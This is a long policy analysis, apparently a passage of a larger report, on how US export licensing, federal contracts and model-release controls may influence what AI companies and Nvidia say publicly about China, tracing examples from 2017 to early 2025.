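# How dealings with the US government shape what AI companies say about China and other states

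## What does an AI company need from the US government?

American AI companies sell to customers in most of the world, but they depend on the US government for several of the things they need most. The Commerce Department decides whether chipmakers may export their best processors, and in June 2026 it decided who could use two of Anthropic's AI models. The Pentagon and civilian agencies choose whether to buy AI products. A company that plans to sell shares also needs investors to believe that the government will not disrupt its business.

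The same companies talk a great deal about foreign states, especially China. Their executives testify to Congress, publish essays and send policy proposals to the White House, describing China as a rival, a danger or a market. An executive who needs a licence has an obvious reason to be careful in front of the people who grant it. It is much harder to establish whether that reason changes what executives say, because they may believe what they are saying, be protecting sales or be reacting to something China has just done. Any answer has to start with what each company needs from the government, who can withhold it and how much money is at stake.

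### The companies and their ties to one another

The question mainly concerns seven companies. Six are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. The seventh, Nvidia, sells the chips that most of these models run on.

Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses, most often for writing software. The investor site inter.capital reports more than 300,000 business customers. Many buy Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Anthropic records the full price of those sales as revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion.

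OpenAI sells ChatGPT to consumers and businesses. Google earns most of its money from advertising, but it also runs a large cloud business, designs its own AI chips and makes the Gemini models. Microsoft sells office software and cloud computing, with AI assistants built into both. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earns almost all of its money from advertising and has released many of its models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. xAI makes the Grok chatbot and belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company.

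Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, its best-known voice on China, has since stepped down as chief executive, and finance chief Colette Kress is filling in, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

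These companies compete, but they also own and supply one another. According to The State of AI, Google reportedly holds about 14% of Anthropic, and Amazon has committed billions to it. The State of AI also puts Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing capacity at roughly $1.25 billion a month through 2029, which makes Anthropic one of SpaceX's biggest customers, even though it is a main rival of SpaceX's subsidiary xAI. Rijo puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at $895.4 billion. Microsoft came out of OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation with a stake of about 27%. Nvidia sells to nearly all of these companies and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models. When the government restricts one of these firms, its competitors therefore bear some of the cost, and a company that supports a policy may be protecting a partner's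 revenue as well as its own.

### How export licensing works

The legal foundation is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president broad and permanent power over exports of "dual-use" items. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) defines these as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules for dual-use items and grants the licences, while the State Department licenses weapons and the Treasury runs financial sanctions.

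A US chipmaker that wants to sell AI processors to a cloud company in Shanghai first has to know whether US rules cover them. The rules cover products that are in the United States or originated there. Corporate Compliance Insights lists two further cases: foreign-made products with more than a minimal share of controlled US content, and those that are the "direct product" of certain US technology or software. The direct-product test lets the US government regulate processors that are made in Taiwan and never enter the United States.

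Whether the chipmaker needs a licence for a covered item depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most goods can go to most countries without one. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that advanced AI chips bound for China have faced controls since October 2022.

If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each review the application and recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without action. When they disagree, the case moves up through an interagency dispute process. BIS then records the decision, often with conditions, and can later check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. This account comes from *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress.

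The study also shows how much discretion a small office has. The part of BIS that reviews applications had 218 funded positions in 2024, one more than in 2013, although its work on China and Russia had grown considerably. Officials at the other departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed conditions without consulting them, even though they had all agreed on those conditions. BIS answered that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Either way, an exporter with billions of dollars at stake has good reason to stay on friendly terms with BIS and its political superiors. Those superiors can also change policy quickly. The Trump administration stopped Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and then announced that it would take a 15% cut of the sales.

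A buyer's identity alone can trigger the licence requirement. BIS keeps the Entity List, which names companies, institutes and people that the government reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has been on it since 2019. Sellers need a licence to send controlled goods to a listed buyer, even if an unlisted buyer in the same country could get them without one.

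Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide for staff at a national laboratory in California, says the release is effectively an export to that person's country of citizenship, and that letting them read a specification or discussing it with them is enough. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. An AI or chip company that hires engineers on work visas may therefore need government permission to let them do their jobs.

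### From chips to models

The same law now applies along the whole supply chain. By early 2025 BIS had used it to control advanced chips, the machines that make them and AI items, as Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI processors depend on, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule extended the controls to model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, but exempted openly published weights. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule.

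In June 2026 the same administration went further than the rule it had shelved, when Commerce told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm called two parts of the reasoning novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought BIS lacked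 that power.

The form of the order matters as much as its legal basis. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. It also skipped the reviews that an ordinary licence application goes through. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision had no interagency review and required none, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce later lifted the restrictions, but the episode showed developers of closed models that a single letter can take a product off the market.

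Ordinary export compliance also gives the government leverage over developers. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reads Anthropic's S-1, the document it filed before selling shares, as admitting that the company's export compliance has not always worked and that it has voluntarily reported violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considerable discretion over how to punish those violations.

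### Federal contracts

The Pentagon often buys new technology through prototype agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules and let it pay a company to build and test something before committing to a large purchase. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Civilian agencies can buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. To gain a foothold in those agencies, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the GSA in August 2025 to supply ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency for a year, and Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents.

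Other federal sales pass through larger contractors. Claude has been available on Amazon's separate government cloud, and in November 2024 Palantir, a defence software company, began offering it to intelligence and defence agencies. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing to the government directly. They share a Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon and Oracle, signed in 2022 and worth up to $9 billion.

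Direct revenue from the government is tiny for a pure AI developer. Anthropic's Pentagon award, which was to run for two years, had a ceiling of $200 million, slightly more than one day's sales at its third-quarter average of about $185 million a day. SpaceX is the exception among the seven, since launching rockets for NASA and the Pentagon is a core part of its business.

### Why exclusion can cost more than the contract

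Losing its own government contracts would do an AI company little harm, but it is more exposed through other businesses that deal with the government. A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work. An aircraft maker whose engineers move between civilian and military projects may find it simpler to stop using the product everywhere than to keep it out of military projects alone. A bank with no defence work may still question whether a supplier in open conflict with Washington is a safe choice for a long contract. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, through which Anthropic reaches many of its customers, are themselves federal contractors.

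After the Pentagon designated Anthropic in February 2026, the company told prospective investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company expected some customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protection, whatever the outcome of the court case.

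Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to include anything that might go wrong. The results so far look milder than the warnings. Anthropic swung to an operating loss in the third quarter, but Rijo traces that to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion from investors in November. Nobody outside the company can say how much it would have earned without the dispute, but it seems clear that the possible loss was many times the value of the contract.

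The government's control over releases has effects on a similar scale. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice in June 2026, so it switched both models off for everyone. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), thought OpenAI might now hesitate over its next release because it feared a similar order could cost it billions in revenue.

### Who depends on what

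Besides these needs, a company's sales in China may influence what it says about the country. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that US AI developers block their services in China and that China's internet filters block them too. Meta's services do not operate there either, but Meta earned $18.4 billion in 2024, about 11% of its revenue, from Chinese firms that advertise to customers abroad. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that China supplied about 1.5% of its revenue. As for stock market listings, PitchBook (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed a confidential S-1, and SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026.

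| Company | Chip licences | Federal contracts | Approval of model releases | Revenue from China | Share listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Indirect, through the supply and price of computing power | Award of up to $200m (2025); president ordered agencies to stop using its models in February 2026 | Direct: licence order on two models in June 2026, since lifted | Does not offer its models there | Completed November 2026 |
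| OpenAI | Indirect at home; direct for data centres abroad | Award of up to $200m (2025); $1 civilian deal | Exposed to the same kind of order | Does not offer its models there | Confidential filing (2026) |
| Google | Direct for data centres abroad | Award of up to $200m (2025); share of $9bn cloud contract | Exposed to the same kind of order | Advertising by Chinese exporters; no published figure | Long public |
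| Meta | Direct for data centres abroad | Slight | Exposed for closed models; open weights harder to control | About 11% (2024) | Long public |
| Microsoft | Direct for data centres abroad | Large software and cloud sales; share of $9bn contract | Exposed, also as a reseller of other firms' models | About 1.5% (2024) | Long public |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Indirect at home; direct for data centres abroad | Award of up to $200m (2025); parent's launch business | Exposed to the same kind of order | No significant AI sales known | Parent listed June 2026 |
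| Nvidia | Direct: needs licences to sell advanced chips to China | Slight; mostly through other sellers | Slight | 13% in the year to January 2025; forecast to January 2027 assumes none from data-centre computing | Long public |

Nvidia and Anthropic have opposite commercial interests in chip sales to China. Nvidia would earn more if Washington let it sell more there, provided that Beijing let Chinese firms buy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that, as of April 2026, those firms had bought none of the chips newly permitted by the US. Anthropic has almost no Chinese sales to lose and competes with Chinese developers everywhere else, so a hard line on China would do its business little harm and might help it. It would probably favour tight chip controls even if it had never wanted a federal contract, so its agreement with Washington on them is weak evidence of government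 influence. Statements that go against a company's commercial interest, or that change when its licences and contracts do, are much stronger evidence.

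## By what routes could that need change what a company says?

Which statements about China help a company depends on what it needs from the US government. A developer that wants a defence contract does better if officials think China is dangerous, while a chipmaker that wants an export licence does better if they think the sale is safe. A company that fears punishment may do best to say nothing. Government influence could therefore produce hostile statements, reassuring ones or silence, so each route by which it might work needs its own prediction.

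Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed a general theory of such relationships, called resource dependence theory, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that because organisations cannot produce everything they need, anyone who controls a missing resource gains some power over them. That power is greater if the resource matters a lot, if the controller is free to decide who gets it and if nobody else supplies it. By that standard, an export licence gives Washington a strong hold over a chipmaker with large foreign sales at stake, while a Pentagon award worth about a day of Anthropic's sales gives it only a weak hold over Anthropic.

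The theory also predicts that organisations comply more when whoever they depend on can check that they have. Officials can read a speech in minutes, and changing a speech costs a company far less than changing a product, so companies will probably change what they say before they change how they do business. Pfeffer and Salancik also expected organisations to look for other suppliers or try to influence whoever they depend on. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of charitable giving by large US companies may be politically motivated, an amount 2.5 times what they give through political action committees, the funds that donate to candidates.

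### Six routes

A company can stress a foreign threat to win contracts, subsidies or lighter regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build human-level AI. He said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". If companies talk about China for this reason, they should do so mostly when asking for something, and they should be asking for things they would have requested anyway. OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan fit this pattern well. Transformer found that they mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to it, including one for looser copyright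 rules on training data.

A company that needs permission to sell has reason to play down the same threat. It will tend to describe its foreign customers as ordinary businesses and its product as less than the best, and to argue that controls only push buyers towards substitutes. It should also express the least concern about whichever country its licence application covers. It can still use the race narrative, as Nvidia did when it called export controls "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world.

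Companies that fear punishment are likely to stay silent or soften their criticism. According to Quartz, the White House graded 553 companies and trade groups on how visibly they had backed the president's domestic policy bill, and aides said they would consult the list when those companies asked for help. Bill George, a former chief executive of the device maker Medtronic, told Fortune (2026) that the many chief executives he knows are "very afraid of being attacked". A Reuters story in Malay Mail (2026) noted that the heads of Exxon Mobil and JPMorgan had still offered mild criticism that January, but only on Venezuelan oil and the Federal Reserve, where their companies had interests. The fear may not be new. Carmel studied about 200 leading chief executives in 2018 and found that most were publicly neutral on Trump, many because they feared retaliation.

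Other companies may adopt the government's aims and vocabulary to keep their access to officials. One sign of this would be wording that changes with the president while the company's products and requests stay the same. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, observed that leading voices in AI had increasingly "mirrored the anti-China talk of Washington". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same national-security framing in the replies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to the Action Plan consultation. But a shared vocabulary does not show who learned it from whom, and Transformer argues that Silicon Valley taught it to Washington.

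Hiring makes it even harder to tell whether the government is influencing a company or the company is influencing the government. Michael Kratsios was Trump's chief technology officer, then a managing director at Scale AI, which sells training data and AI services to the Pentagon among others, and then a senior AI official in Trump's second term. A former official brings a company contacts, as well as sincere views and habits of speech. If hiring matters, a company's tone should shift when its senior staff change, even when it has no prospect of a contract. A company whose former executive now writes White House policy may also sound like the White House because it helped shape that policy.

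A company can also tell investors that it matters to the nation, which suggests steady government demand and perhaps a rescue if the company gets into trouble. *AI's False Gods* (2025), by AI Now Institute researchers critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of an AI race makes AI firms look "too strategically important" to fail. It quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, telling investors in early 2025 that "we are dedicating our company to the service of the West". Claims like Karp's should become more common as a share sale approaches and be stronger on investor calls than in meetings with foreign customers.

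### Four other explanations

Executives may believe what they say. Transformer, which is very critical of talk of an AI race, accepts that some of the people who promote it are "true believers with legitimate concerns". An executive who does believe it should hold the same position before any money is at stake, and under presidents of both parties. Contracts and hawkish talk could still go together without the contracts changing anyone's mind, because people who fear China are keener to work for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon may prefer suppliers who share its outlook.

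Ordinary commercial interest, such as Anthropic's interest in tight chip controls, is harder to separate from government influence. Leung studies the positions on China that S&P 500 companies took in their annual filings between 2017 and 2023. He theorises that companies defend free trade when they profit from favourable markets or state patronage, and criticise it when they face tough competition or predatory officials. How a company fares in China could therefore explain its tone even if it wanted nothing from Washington.

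New facts about China can change everyone's position at once. Kuntz traces the hardening of opinion in Washington to events including the theft of US government personnel records, industrial espionage, confrontations in the South China Sea, the repression of the Uyghurs and Beijing's tolerance of Russia's war in Ukraine. If such facts explain why companies change what they say, companies with quite different needs should shift at about the same time and cite the same events.

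The last rival explanation is public opinion. Wildau, of the consultancy Teneo, advised companies that negative American views of China were making businesses cautious about defending trade with it in public. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by Fortune, says that in a polarised country any political statement will anger some employees, shareholders or board members, so executives do best to keep quiet unless the core of the business is at stake. Executives who feared the president would keep quiet too. Elected officials also follow public opinion, so a company that does the same will often seem to be following the government.

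### Does it matter that the race is real?

The AI Now Institute has argued against race talk the longest. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) argues that industry and national-security figures use the race to resist antitrust and privacy law and to win state support for large-scale AI. Its best evidence concerns policies that have little to do with China. At a Senate hearing in 2018, a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes, which included a prepared response to proposals to break up Facebook: a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry lobby group, whose members included Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple, published a paper on the national-security dangers of several antitrust bills. Former senior defence officials followed with a similarly worded letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.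 The institute points out that Beijing was meanwhile tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

The usual reply is that China really is competing. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes it as the United States' main competitor in AI, and attributes this to government support for industry, strong technology companies, many scientists, plentiful data and a huge domestic market. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer quoted in Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, accepts that "the competition itself is real". He adds that people use the narrative "to unlock" other policies, such as overriding state AI laws and building infrastructure faster, and that each should be judged on its own merits.

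Khawam seems to be right. Zuckerberg may have believed what his notes said, and a breakup may still have been a bad idea, but the AI Now Institute's examples show that companies invoke China when they want something else. With any statement about the race, it is useful to ask which policy the speaker is using it to support. Democrats invoke the race too, sometimes against the president. Roll Call quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accusing the administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race" by letting chips go to China. So talking about a race doesn't by itself show deference to the White House. It also no longer serves the whole industry. By 2025 the AI Now Institute was calling it a "double-edged sword", because the same argument that won AI developers support had closed a huge market to Nvidia.

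### Four tests

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a company's language changes just after a contract, a licence or a threat, the event may have caused the change. But a company that wants a contract has most reason to please officials before it gets one, so the period examined should start when it applies. Licensing reversals, such as the one over Nvidia's H20 chip, are especially informative because facts about China rarely reverse on the same dates.

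Comparing what executives tell different audiences can show whether they are holding something back. Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 70 executives that Yale's School of Management conducted at a private meeting in September 2025. Of these, 71% said that tariffs had harmed their businesses, and 74% thought the courts were right to find the tariffs illegal as the administration had imposed them. In public, business leaders were keeping fairly quiet. The survey covers only people who chose to attend, and Axios could not tell which of them had answered, but it is hard to explain so large a gap between private and public statements by what executives believe. For AI companies, the audiences to compare are Congress, investors, staff and foreign customers. Trade associations belong in the comparison too, because Wildau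 suggests using them instead of statements by senior executives.

We can also compare companies that need different things from the government. If all seven companies harden their language in the same month, including Meta, which has little federal business, then federal contracts are a poor explanation. If only the companies bidding for contracts do so, contracts are a more likely explanation. But companies with different needs usually have different businesses too. Nvidia and Anthropic want different things from BIS, but they also have different products, customers and founders.

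The strongest evidence that a company believes what it says is a statement against its own interest, such as a chipmaker endorsing a control that will reduce its sales, or a developer criticising the officials who decide on its licences. Judging whether a statement is against a company's interest requires considering everything the company might gain from it. A developer that defies the Pentagon, for example, may lose a contract but win over engineers and European customers. A statement that serves the company's interest may still be sincere, so the test can't show that a company is insincere.

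### A worked comparison

Timing and differences between companies are stronger evidence together than separately. Suppose company A wins a defence contract and company B does not. A researcher reads 100 of each company's statements about China from the year before the contract and 100 from the year after. The table shows how many describe China as a threat, using invented figures.

| | Before | After | Change |
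|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (wins a contract) | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Company B (no contract) | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 15 |

Company A's count rose by 30, while Company B's rose by 15 without a contract. If A's count would also have risen by 15 without a contract, then the contract accounts for the other 15. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The estimate depends on that assumption, and nobody can observe what A's count would have been without the contract.

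Actual events cast doubt on this assumption. On January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as capable as the leading American ones but built with far less computing power. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke it. A comparison of 2024 with 2025 therefore captures the combined effects of a new president, a new policy and a new fact about China.

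Suppose A sells AI models in direct competition with DeepSeek, while B sells online advertising. R1 might then have raised A's count by 25 and B's by 15. The contract would account for only 5 of A's increase, a third of what the table suggests. The same four numbers could also understate the contract's effect. If R1 raised both counts by only 5, and the other 10 of B's increase came from hoping to win the next contract, then the contract raised A's count by 25.

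The small number of companies is a further problem. If contracts had no effect and each of the seven companies were equally likely to show the largest rise, a single company that won a contract would still show it one time in seven, or about 14%. Researchers usually want such a coincidence to be no more likely than 5%, which would take at least 20 companies. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards look like a better test, since four of the seven received one in the same month, and those four would show the four largest rises by chance only one time in 35. But the Pentagon chose companies that had suitable models and wanted the work, so they may already have been moving towards the Pentagon's position.

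### Evidence from other companies

The most careful study of money and advocacy examines a different kind of dependence, that of nonprofits on corporate donors. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) uses the public comments that US agencies must invite before they finalise a rule. It matches 981,232 comments that appeared to come from organisations between 2003 and 2016 with tax records of grants from corporate foundations. The main sample contains 892 large companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received a corporate foundation grant and commented at least once.

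A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it money in the preceding year. The effect remained when Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself over time. They did this because some pairs, such as an oil company and a pro-drilling charity, share interests whether or not money changes hands. A pair's comments were also most similar in the year just after a grant. When a recent grantee had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final version was more similar to the donor's comment.

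Bertrand and colleagues offer two readings of this. Nonprofits may change their comments in exchange for support, or companies may give money to nonprofits that already agree with them at that moment, helping them speak up. They find the second reading less plausible than it sounds, because companies would have to time their gifts very precisely, but they do not rule it out. The same doubt applies to Pentagon contracts. AI companies are also much richer than most nonprofits, and a grant that keeps a small charity running probably wins more loyalty than an award worth a day's sales wins from an AI company.

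Evidence on the government as the patron is thinner, but one example is striking. Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy, in *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges and its Impact on Corporate Disclosures*, searched the annual reports of S&P 500 companies for language about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The share using "DEI" or a similar term fell from 90% in 2024 to 8% in early 2026. In between, Trump required federal contractors to certify that they ran no unlawful DEI programmes, and the Justice Department began pursuing false certifications as fraud. Yet 55% of the companies still discussed diversity in some form, often using words such as "inclusion" or "culture", so the vocabulary changed much more than the subject did.

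It is unclear how much of the fall came from contracts. Delikat and colleagues list the importance of federal contracts as one influence on how and when companies made changes in 2025, but they do not compare contractors with other companies. Non-contractors had reason to worry too. In 2026 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, wrote to the 500 largest US companies to warn them about such programmes. The threat was also explicit and legal, which makes it more definite than anything an AI company faces when deciding how to describe China.

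Closeness to government can change what a company says by giving it information, even if the company is not afraid. *Insider Trading Reforms and Corporate Transparency* (2025) examines a 2012 law that barred executive-branch officials from profiting from non-public information. Using difference-in-differences, it finds that companies with significant government contracts gave investors fewer and vaguer forecasts after the law. It proposes that they did so because they had lost access to insights about policy. An AI company that works with intelligence agencies might likewise talk more about Chinese espionage because officials have told it things that other companies do not know.

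*In the Middle* (Liu, Zhang and Vortherms, 2022) examines why some American multinationals took political action over the tariffs in the trade war with China that began in 2018, while others did not. According to Niccum's (2023) summary, a company's business model, ownership, experience in China and size of investment there all shaped how it saw the political risk. *Between Two Worlds* (Cui, 2025) draws on other research to describe a common compromise, in which companies neither leave China nor openly oppose tariffs, since open opposition could bring a federal backlash. This research gives some support to the silence route, but it also shows how much a company's position in China matters.

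None of these studies measures how an export licence affects what a company says about a foreign state. The nearest parallel is Beijing, which uses access to its market in much the same way. Cook (2023) told a congressional commission that China uses investment, market access and legal risk to dictate what foreign companies say even outside China. Her examples include China's pressure in 2018 on airlines and hotel chains whose drop-down menus listed places such as Taiwan as countries. Chinese officials made their demands openly, so cause and effect are easy to see. When an American company softens a speech because it guesses what BIS would prefer, there is no public demand to link to the change.

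## How did company language about China change between administrations?

Officials rarely tell American companies publicly what to say about China, but they do publish their own policy on China and AI. That policy has changed several times since 2017, and after each change we can check whether companies changed their language to match.

### The first Trump administration

For decades before 2017, US governments tried to draw China into the international trading system and expected it to become freer as a result. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) dates the change to Trump's first National Security Strategy, in 2017, which treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat for the first time. Trump imposed tariffs, and Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Most of these measures targeted trade or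 individual companies, and few had much to do with AI.

In 2017, China's State Council announced a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to that year. In October 2018, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies.

Altman's reported pitch to intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" also dates from 2017. Washington had no policy on human-level AI for him to repeat, and OpenAI was then a small non-profit laboratory. He seems to have based a request for funding on what officials were starting to worry about. That is a kind of government influence, but much weaker than a contract or a licence could exert.

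Mark Zuckerberg's change of tone is easier to follow because it happened in public. In 2016, while China was blocking Facebook, he jogged through Tiananmen Square in what Transformer describes as a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. Two years later he testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if Congress restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, US firms would fall behind Chinese competitors with different rules.

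Washington hardened its China policy between Zuckerberg's jog in Beijing and his testimony to Congress, so the timing fits government influence. But Facebook's position had changed at least as much. Beijing had not let Facebook operate in China, and Congress was now considering regulating the company. Zuckerberg also criticized Chinese technology companies, which competed with Facebook, rather than the Chinese exporters that bought its advertising. Fear of regulation and commercial interest can explain most of the change in his language without any wish to please the White House.

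The contracts explanation fits defence suppliers better. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper urged technology companies to work with the military and cited China's ambitions. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget on the same grounds. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir and Scale depend on the Pentagon far more than Google or OpenAI do, and both won large contracts from it.

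### The Biden administration

Joe Biden's administration worried less about particular Chinese firms and more about China's place in the whole supply chain. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise on the technology, warned that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade unless it acted. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes the warning. The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and build closer ties with commercial AI companies. It also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

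In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* calls this a decisive shift because the controls targeted the computing power used for frontier AI.

Biden's officials talked about China much more in private than in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who said that every background conversation with the president's senior aides "came back to China". The aides were concerned about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in private they described each decision as a way to stop China getting ahead. A company that wanted to please them therefore had reason to talk about safety in public and about China in meetings. Companies' public statements from these years may understate how far they had adopted the government's view.

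It is also hard to say where the government's view came from. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the 2021 commission, which Transformer describes as full of industry insiders. Schmidt did not want to cut China off completely. Phenomenal World quotes him in 2022 accepting that some separation was necessary but insisting that "China's tech sector continues to benefit American businesses".

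Altman's message in 2023 varied with his audience. In May he testified in a series of Senate hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses those hearings and finds that industry witnesses, including Altman, tied American values to unrestricted AI development, and that several senators then took up the idea. Altman also asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. In June he spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing, praising Chinese researchers and asking for their help in making advanced AI safe.

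By July 2024 Altman's emphasis had changed. In a Washington Post article, "Who will control the future of AI?", he wrote that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states. He asked for better security, more data centres and power stations, and a clearer policy on exports. He still wanted dialogue with China about global norms, but this was now a small part of his argument.

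Biden was president throughout, so a change of administration cannot explain the shift. Some of it probably comes from the audience, since Altman addressed Chinese researchers in one case and Washington readers in the other. OpenAI also needed more from the government by 2024, including help building data centres. The article ties a harder line on China to a list of requests, as the contracts and subsidies route predicts, but it keeps the appeal for dialogue, so the evidence is mixed.

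Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that October. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" strategy, which he credited to a draft from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. A group of allied countries would expand their AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to keep up. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a military strengthened by AI. The Biden administration had already been restricting chip exports for two years, so Amodei was endorsing existing policy. His statements after the policy changed are much better evidence of what he believed.

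In 2024, Meta was concerned that the government might restrict open-weight models such as its Llama family. Semafor reports that Meta and others ran publicity campaigns for such models because the Biden administration was unenthusiastic about them. According to Responsible Statecraft, Meta also spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a campaign group whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The Decoder's *Meta touts its "American open-source AI models" as key to out-AI China* describes how Meta then offered Llama to US agencies and defence contractors. At the time, reports that Chinese researchers had used Llama to develop military applications were awkward for Meta. Its patriotic language therefore seems intended more to fend off regulation than to win contracts.

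### From containment to export

Trump's return changed policy more than it changed how companies talked about China. On January 21, 2025, the day after the inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had been making the same argument for years, so the advertisement reflects a new audience more than a change in the company's views. Wang moved to Meta that June.

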